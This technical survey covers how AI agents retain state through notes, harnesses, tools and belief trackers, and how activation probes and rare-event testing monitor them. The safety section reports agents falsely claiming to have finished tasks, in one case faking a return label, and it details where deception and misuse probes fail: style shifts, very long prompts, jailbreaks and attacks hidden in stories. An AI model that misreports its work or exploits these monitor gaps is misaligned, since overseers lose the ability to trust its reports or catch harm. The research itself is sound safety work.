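A note preserves only the information the model writes into it. Suppose an agent condenses ten pages of log, which include a valve's position, into "all readings normal, tank at 148" and discards the original. No later hidden state can contain the valve's position, because the remaining text doesn't determine it.

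A false note can do more harm than a missing one, because later steps build on it. In Song and Cai's puzzles, the agents' written descriptions usually went wrong before their first invalid action. In *Continual Harness*, Karten gives every entry in an agent's memory a confidence grade, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule the agent has repeatedly confirmed. This should make guesses less likely to govern later decisions. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) point out in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* that an agent can have a memory and still use it badly. For example, it may store "valve shut" and then fail to revise it when a new entry reports that someone opened the valve. To test for such failures, they propose planting contradictions and varying the distance between a fact and its use, but they report no results yet.

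### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. A harness is the program that connects a model to the game and determines how much of its past the model sees. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared the same model on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models.

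| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score from each column, but those scores come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap is at least 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher on the adapter with no reasoning effort (the bottom row) than on the Standard harness with maximum effort.

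The weights were the same in both columns, so a permanent gap in what Astra had learned can't explain the difference. Astra could evidently work out the games when it had access to enough of its own past. Some of what it kept was world state, such as the note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and the direction the player is facing. On the adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, which would be hard to do without tracking the state somewhere.

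These results suggest that state kept outside the hidden states matters a lot, but they don't isolate the cause. The adapter changes both retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning also contains plans, rejected guesses and rules of the game, any of which could help as much as a record of the current state. Since OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, the Standard harness may lower scores partly because it is unfamiliar.

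An earlier test has the same weakness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with both settings on, and that the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI gives no score for either setting alone, and it tested its own model with its own software.

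Running all four combinations of the two settings would separate their effects. An experimenter could then test whether the game state is the important part of the retained reasoning by replacing that reasoning with an equally long, accurate description of the current game. If the score stayed high, the plans and guesses in the reasoning would have mattered little.

A memory and a code interpreter don't guarantee a good score. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, one system with both scores 5.2% on the public games, and another, which builds an executable model of each game, scores 38.1%. The difference may come from the underlying language models as much as from the tools.

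The benchmark is now of little use for such comparisons. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) says a newer Astra launched on 17 November, and TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first model to reach 100%. A single perfect score can't show how much the harness contributed. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, so they are easier to track than a plant with faulty gauges and unrecorded repairs.

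### Exact work done by code

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness where it could run its own programs, which can store values exactly while they run. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find paths, then programs for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

Code fixes arithmetic even more directly. An interpreter that receives 148 × 37 returns 5,476, whether or not any hidden state in the model represents the product, so changing the loss or the embeddings to suit numbers matters less for such a task. But the interpreter can use only the numbers the model passes to it. If the model has kept "about 150" and writes 150 × 37, the interpreter returns 5,550 instead of 5,476. The model now has to copy the original number instead of calculating with it. Copying is usually easier while the original digits are still in the context,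 so the risk of error is greatest after a summary has rounded them.

Tools can also fetch facts that a summary left out. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that predicts what a company's software would return if an agent took an action, without executing the action. Earlier simulators gave a language model one fixed summary of the software's state, which could omit a record needed for the prediction. The new simulator makes read-only queries one at a time, using each answer to choose the next query. It then uses Python to construct long outputs, because a model that retypes a document may drop or alter parts of it.

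They show why the order of queries matters with a chain of D lookups, where each result points to one of K possible next items. If δ is the acceptable chance of error and β is the number of bits in the final answer, the numbers of reads needed are

- choosing each query after seeing the last result: at most D + 1
- choosing all queries in advance: at least (1 − δ − 1/β) · K^D

Suppose a log entry leads to a valve's record, the record to a production batch, and the batch to a test report, with ten possibilities at each step. For δ = 0.1 and β = 100, four reads are enough in the first case, while the second needs at least 890. A database that already linked valves to test reports would remove most of the first case's advantage.

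In the experiments, agents used the simulator to try out possible courses of action before choosing one. On the third level of AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, the success rate with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a single candidate was 33.3%, up from 2.3% with a one-prompt simulator. Across all settings, the average gain was 40 percentage points over the one-prompt simulator and 12 points over a specially trained one. The new design changed several things at once (sequential queries, separate subagents and Python), so these averages don't measure each one's contribution.

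### Rewarding outcomes

Reinforcement learning changes which facts are worth keeping. In its simplest form, each scored answer moves the weights in the direction

A · Σ ∇ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and A, the advantage, is how much better the outcome was than expected. This resembles the weighted loss that Helm and colleagues used, except that the weight comes from the outcome and applies to text the model wrote itself. Unlike theirs, the weight can also be negative, which makes the tokens of a failed answer less probable.

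In the earlier pump example, starting the pump with a full tank earned a reward of 10 if the valve was open and −100 if it was shut. If the valve is open on 99% of shifts, an agent that always starts the pump earns 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9 on average, while one that knows the valve's position earns 9.9. Knowing the position raises the average reward by about 11%, whereas it lowered the loss by about 0.002% in the earlier example of next-token training.

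This works only if the reward depends on the valve. If the valve is open in every training run, or the program checks only whether the agent started the pump, an agent that ignores the valve scores just as well. Training can also discard information that doesn't change the best action, such as whether the tank is full or half full, even if a later task needs it. Rare events remain difficult too. If the valve is shut in 1% of runs, nearly three quarters of 32-run batches will include no run with a shut valve. A simulator can make shut valves more common, but the agent may then expect them too often.

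### Teaching an agent to describe the state

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, tested whether agents learn better from rewards if they first learn to describe the current state and predict the next one. They used three small puzzles: Sokoban, in which the player pushes a box onto a target; FrozenLake, in which the player crosses slippery ice without falling into a hole; and Sudoku on a 4×4 grid. The models had between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their method, SPA, has four steps:

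1. Add the coordinates of the important objects to the raw picture of the board, which consists of text symbols.
2. Let the model play, describing the current state and predicting the next one in its written reasoning.
3. Replace those descriptions and predictions with the true states from the simulator, and fine-tune the model on the corrected text.
4. Train the model with reinforcement learning on success in the puzzle.

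The third step still minimises cross-entropy on each token, but the text now spells out the state, so a model has to work out the state to predict the text well.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In each cell, the first figure is the success rate on one attempt and the second is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds:

| Training | FrozenLake | Sokoban | Sudoku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
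| None on these puzzles | 17.2% / 49.2% | 16.3% / 47.3% | 1.6% / 11.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 22.1% / 30.7% | 25.6% / 34.0% | 0% / 0% |
| The same, with coordinates | 27.6% / 34.8% | 52.7% / 53.9% | 39.1% / 72.3% |
| The same, with an added reward for correct states | 37.7% / 43.0% | 44.5% / 50.0% | 0% / 0% |
| SPA | 70.9% / 75.0% | 59.8% / 69.5% | 59.6% / 94.9% |

In Sokoban, the coordinates account for 27 of the 34 points by which SPA beat plain reinforcement learning in single-attempt success rate. The picture of the board already determines the coordinates, so they made existing information easier to use without adding any. Before reinforcement learning, they left the model's success rate almost unchanged (15.7%), so it still had to learn to use them. In FrozenLake, most of the gain came from fine-tuning on true states. The 3-billion-parameter model did worse in Sokoban with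 coordinates than without them (26.2% against 31.4%), although full SPA brought it to 49.7%.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the method, mainly in Sokoban. Fine-tuning gave no benefit when they masked the states in the text. When they kept the model's own descriptions, including the mistakes, the final success rate was 39.2%, lower than with coordinates and no fine-tuning. Training stagnated when they replaced the coordinates with random ones. The method therefore needed accurate states, and the format alone did not help. The source of the examples also mattered, since fine-tuning on random moves gave a success rate of only 20.2%.

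To show that predicting the next state helps beyond writing a plan, the paper compares a model that did both (36.3%) with one that only planned (25.6%). This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the model that only planned was trained with reinforcement learning alone, without the fine-tuning the other model received.

The agents never became accurate simulators, as their predictions matched the true next state 32% of the time after fine-tuning and about 47% later on. The skill also didn't transfer between games. A model trained on Sokoban solved FrozenLake 15.9% of the time, slightly less often than the untrained model. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, SPA raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 30.4% to 52.1%. All the figures come from single runs, and the method needs a simulator that provides the true state. The study also didn't probe hidden states,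 so it's unclear whether SPA added missing information to them or only made existing information easier to use.

### Belief trackers outside the model

A separate program can track the state instead. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, give a language model only a list of probabilities for the possible states, and hide the history of actions and observations from it. With b(s) for the probability of state s, the program updates the list in two steps after each action a and observation o:

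- prediction: b̄(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s), summed over the states s
- correction: b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · b̄(s′), divided by the sum of this product over all states

For example, a valve's gauge might be right 80% of the time, with a 10% chance that someone opens or closes the valve between readings. The program starts with a 50% probability that the valve is open. One "open" reading raises this to 80%, the possible change lowers it to 74%, and a second "open" reading raises it to about 92%. The program gives the same probability for any two logs with the same readings, however they are worded, but a language model reading the logs isn't guaranteed to.

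Chattopadhayay and Halder tested this on a simulated network attack and on the Tiger problem, a textbook puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. They report that in both tests the tracker improved rewards, the accuracy of the probabilities and the consistency of decisions. The alternatives they tested included a language model that kept track of its beliefs in prose. The paper's theorem guarantees that the probabilities are enough for choosing the best action, but the language model may still choose a bad one. The tracker also needs the correct probabilities for moving between states and a full list of those states, because no reading can raise the probability of a state, such as a leaking seal, that isn't on the list.

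SPA needs the true states only during training, but the tracker needs a correct model of the environment whenever it runs. Researchers therefore tested both in small environments whose rules they already knew.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*. They turned the written rules of a game called FLUX into a simulator. Agents trained on its explicit states won about 79% of their games, while language models playing from text won 11% and often made invalid moves or lost track of the position. But the agents had practised the game with reinforcement learning, so the gap reflects training as well as access to the state.

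### What post-training costs

Reinforcement learning can make a model succeed more often on a single attempt but in fewer ways. In Chen and colleagues' Sokoban results, reinforcement learning alone raised success on one attempt from 16.3% to 25.6% but lowered the chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 47.3% to 34.0%. FrozenLake showed the same pattern. Both measures rose in ALFWorld and an online shopping task, whose descriptions are closer to ordinary text.

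There is also evidence that training on human preferences makes models worse at predicting the next token of ordinary documents. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found this when they compared such models with their base models. They suggest that the trained models concentrate probability on phrases that recur across their answers to a prompt. These phrases help hold a long answer together, but favoring them leaves less probability for documents that lack them. The models tested are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

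Some of this decline in prediction follows from the objective and needn't involve any loss of information. Suppose operators in a certain situation write "start" 60% of the time and "wait" 40%, and starting is the better choice. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives "start" a probability of 0.6, while expected reward is highest at a probability of 1. The hidden states could be identical in both cases, with only the output layer changed. Training a new output layer on ordinary text, using the frozen hidden states of the models from before and after reinforcement learning, would help to distinguish a changed output from lost information. After reinforcement learning, the probability of "start" measures how likely the model is to choose that action and is no longer a reliable forecast of what an operator would write.

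## Consequences for safety monitoring and testing

Suppose an agent starts a plant's pump while the upstream valve is shut. If the agent's hidden states are the same as they would be with the valve open, a monitor that reads those states will give both situations the same score, so it can't flag the dangerous one without also flagging the safe one. The missing information would then both cause the error and hide it from the monitor. If the hidden states do differ, a monitor could catch the error, but only if it has been trained to recognise such cases.

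### From lost information to harm

A wrong belief about the state of a system can lead an agent to act wrongly, at least in simulations. In Song and Cai's failed runs, a false description of the state usually came before the first invalid action. This is evidence that false beliefs lead to bad actions, but not that next-token training causes false beliefs. A mistake about permissions could plausibly have the same effect, though Song and Cai did not test this. For example, an agent that had lost track of an instruction to leave a pump off might start it.

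*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 477 versions of everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each version added some pressure, such as a corrupted file, a limit on queries or an order from a supposed authority. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up an email account. It used up its quota of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

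This looks like an agent that has lost track of its own actions, but the study can't establish that because it only compared reports with the execution record. A model could also represent the outcome correctly and still write a false report. Another case fits this second explanation better. An agent that couldn't read a return label wrote its own text file under the original filename and reported that it had sent the label. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the failure, so training on such scores could encourage false reports even when no information is missing.

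A model could plausibly misjudge a rare hazard and contribute to an accident, and there is evidence for the early steps in this process. Models do worse on rare words, and the open-source models in Badhe and colleagues' survey often missed rare diseases. An agent with the same weakness could treat an unusual pressure pattern as a routine fault. These results don't show whether such errors lead to actions. A model could also overestimate a hazard that news reports mention often.

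If the dose limit is 5.7 × 10² units, a prescription for 580 units exceeds it by 10. Yuchi and colleagues found that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters often get comparisons of this kind wrong. The error is well documented, but an overdose is only a plausible consequence of it, and a system that compares the numbers with code would avoid it. The error is awkward to monitor because the model's hidden states can contain the right comparison even when its answer is wrong.

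### Monitors that read hidden states

An activation monitor is a probe that runs while people are using the model. For the hidden states h₁, …, hₙ at one layer, a simple linear monitor computes

score = (1/n) Σ w·hⱼ + b

and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so the monitor adds very little cost. All the earlier cautions about probe controls apply to it.

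Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones, so describing its accuracy at any threshold requires two numbers, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. AUC combines all thresholds into one figure, and it can be high even if the detection rate is poor at every threshold with a tolerable false-alarm rate.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on synthetic examples and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests that involve tools. The best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while the best language model used as a monitor detected 55%. The probe needed about a millionth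 of the computation. Adding as few as 32 examples from a new setting to the probe's training data significantly improved its performance.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is high if high-stakes conversations are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations are high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them and about 999 of the others, so only 4% of alarms would be correct. This may be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a closer check, which is how McKenzie and colleagues propose to use the probe. They used GPT-4o to label the test cases and discarded the ambiguous ones, so detection could be worse on real traffic, which includes borderline cases.

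Probes that read only the last token did consistently poorly in this study, and probes that read every token did best. A monitor that reads only the last token could therefore miss a valve entry that the model can still access through attention.

### Detecting deception

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to detect misleading reports. They had a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, read records of the agents' runs, and they probed its hidden states. On real runs by Gemini models, the probe for explicit false claims had an AUC of 0.979. The other results depended heavily on the threshold:

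| False alarms per neutral turn | Runs with false claims detected | Runs with any misleading report detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

Only 37 runs contained false claims, so the first two figures in the middle column represent 7 and 21 runs. The table also counts false alarms per turn but detections per run. The agents took 16 turns on average. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest 16-turn runs, and a rate of 5% would do so in 56%. The probe also read what GLM computed from the transcript, so we can't tell from these results whether Gemini's own hidden states contained the truth.

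Deception probes can also fail on kinds of deception that their training didn't cover. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 9B process the same factual statements under two prompts, one telling it to pretend to be honest and one telling it to pretend to be deceptive. A probe trained to tell the two apart had an average AUC of only 0.689 across ten datasets of the model's own responses. On one dataset about lying under pressure, its AUC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Probes trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so in those cases the hidden states contained a usable signal that the generically trained probe hadn't picked up.

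Choosing the best prompt for each kind of deception raised the average to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues chose these prompts after seeing the results, so that figure is closer to an upper bound than to what a developer should expect. They recommend separate probes for particular threats.

A change in writing style can make a deception probe fail. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that AUCs were at least 0.998 on clean data at four model sizes but collapsed when the style changed. Training on varied styles brought the average back to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles the probes hadn't seen. This is encouraging for variation developers can anticipate, but a plant's operators may change the format of their logs in ways the training data didn't cover.

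### Misuse monitors at Google and Anthropic

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on several other kinds of input, including prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The table compares three of the probes, which differ in how they combine scores across tokens, with a version of Gemini that simply read the prompt and classified it:

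| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks hidden in a story missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary very long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
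| Highest single-token scores | 9.5% | 0% | 7.6% | 38.5% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. The linear probe missed nearly all the very long attacks because it averaged over every token. A 100-token attack in 900,000 tokens of harmless code contributes only 1/9,000 of the average. Using the highest single-token scores instead fixed this but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, probably because a few of their many tokens score high by chance. The probe in the second row avoided both problems without training on long prompts, which raised the training cost 22-fold in a separate experiment. It still missed more than 40% of attacks hidden in a story.

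Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model. They say their findings informed the misuse probes that now run in Gemini, though the published results come from test sets, not live traffic.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a similar design. A probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which adds about 1% to the computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on this system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. This is good evidence that the system rarely blocks ordinary users, but it doesn't measure how many harmful requests get through.

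### How an average hides a gap

Suppose 2% of harmful cases involve a rare hazard, and a monitor detects 20% of those and 95% of the rest. Its overall detection rate is

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 95% = 93.5%

A developer who sees only the 93.5% average has little reason to suspect a problem. The average also gives little incentive to fix it, because raising detection of the rare hazard from 20% to 70% would add only 1 percentage point to the overall rate, about as much as raising detection of everything else from 95% to 96%.

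A single error figure can hide an almost complete failure on one kind of input. Google's linear probe, for example, missed 99% of very long attacks, but its weighted test error was only 6.2%. The weighting counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which was reasonable for its purpose.

Scoring each kind of hazard separately would expose such gaps, as it does for rare words, but testers have to collect the rare cases deliberately. With 100 examples of one hazard, a tester can estimate its detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. If that hazard makes up 2% of harmful cases, a random sample would need about 5,000 harmful cases to include 100 examples of it.

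### Why ordinary tests miss rare outputs

Even a large test can miss a failure that will happen many times in use. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper end of a 95% bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure probability p could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A system that handles a million requests a day could then fail 300 times a day without contradicting the test. To lower this bound to one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure, all drawn from the same kinds of input as real use.

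Importance sampling can reduce that number by drawing from a different distribution, p*, in which failures are common, and then correcting for the change. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write the method for a model that produces a completion x with probability p(x):

P(failure) = average of f(x) · p(x)/p*(x), with x drawn from p*

Here f(x) is 1 if the completion is a failure and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, only one completion counts as a failure, and the model produces it with a probability of one in a million. If its probability under p* is 0.1, about 100 of 1,000 samples from p* will be failures. Each has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁵/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, which matches the true probability. Sampling directly from the model would usually take hundreds of thousands of completions to find one failure.

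Finding a suitable p* is the hard part. Dorman and colleagues multiply the model's probability by e^(−λφ(x)), where φ is some measurable property of the text and λ sets how strongly to favour unusual values. To sample from this distribution, a program repeatedly cuts a completion at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a fixed rule. They demonstrated this on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it would write text that is very hard to read. They chose such a small model because it can generate millions of samples with little compute.

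### Estimates in the far tail

The failure may also depend on a rare input. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating how often a random input makes a given token the model's top prediction. They used Wu and Hilton's benchmark, which includes transformers of one, two and four layers and eight input distributions. The true probabilities, found by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

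Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the target token. For the rarest tokens, they often found none and so estimated a probability of zero. A safety team could easily mistake that estimate for evidence that the output is impossible.

Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, extrapolates from the model's hidden states. It works in four steps:

1. Collect the final hidden states for n ordinary inputs, and rescale them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated.
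2. Split each state into a part along the direction that favours the target token and a part containing everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial states.
4. Estimate the share of these states for which the target token would win.

With 10,000 inputs, this method gives 100 million combinations, so its estimate is almost never zero. However, it treats the two parts as independent, and uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other. Its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

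Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one state in ten passes a first threshold, one in ten of those passes a second, and so on for six thresholds, the probability is 10⁻⁶. At each threshold, a program keeps the hidden states that pass, copies them and changes the copies slightly to look for states closer to the target. The estimates were less biased overall, but individual errors varied more, and some estimates were far too low. Which method scored better depended on how errors were weighted. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates were weighted much more heavily than overestimates, because it tended to overestimate.

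These results come from tiny models given independent random tokens as input, and nobody knows whether they hold for large models with realistic prompts. The reference probabilities are also uncertain. A token with a true probability of one in a billion would appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate of its probability would have a standard error of nearly 50%.

All these methods estimate how the model behaves, not what its representation has lost. Quadratic logit decomposition uses hidden states, but only to estimate how often the output layer would choose a token. If an agent starts the pump while the valve is shut once in a million runs, we can't tell from that rate whether its hidden states lacked the valve's position or contained it but the agent didn't use it.

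### A test plan for one fact

To test whether an agent keeps and uses the fact that an upstream valve is shut, a tester could start by generating pairs of plant logs with a simulator. The logs in each pair should differ only in what determines the valve's position, and the correct decision about the pump should be opposite in each. The tester should group the pairs by whether the log gives the position directly or only implies it, how far back the evidence is, and how common the wording is. The first two tests need access to the model's hidden states, so outsiders can't run them on most commercial systems.

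1. **Probe.** Train a probe to read the valve's position at every layer, both where the evidence appears and just before the decision. Compare it with the usual baselines, and test it on groups left out of its training. If it fails, try other labels, a stronger probe and minimal pairs before concluding that the information is missing.
2. **Intervention.** Take hidden states from the "shut" log and patch them into the run on the "open" log. If the agent now leaves the pump off, the patched states contain something its decision depends on. A random change of the same size should have much less effect. If patching the last position does nothing, patch the tokens that record the valve, because the model may retrieve the position from there.
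3. **Behavioural test.** Run the complete system, with its notes, summaries and tools, on both logs. Count the times it starts the pump with the valve shut and the times it refuses with the valve open, since an agent that never started the pump would pass a test of the first error alone. Ask it for the valve's position separately, because Task2Quiz found that completing tasks is a poor guide to what an agent knows.
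4. **Rare-case test.** Run at least 3,000 independent trials with a shut valve in each difficult group. If none fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in that group is about 0.1%. To estimate something rarer, use importance sampling, but first check the method on a failure common enough to count directly. Treat an estimate of zero as a failed search.

Sampling shifts at random would be a poor substitute for the last test. If the valve is shut on 1% of shifts, 10,000 random shifts include only about 100 with a shut valve, and 100 trials without a failure only bound the failure rate on those shifts at 3%. The tester should also run the activation monitor on every failure from the last two tests and report its detection rate for each group. If the remaining risk is too high, engineers can add an interlock that reads the valve's sensor and blocks the pump, which works even if the model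 has completely lost the valve's position.
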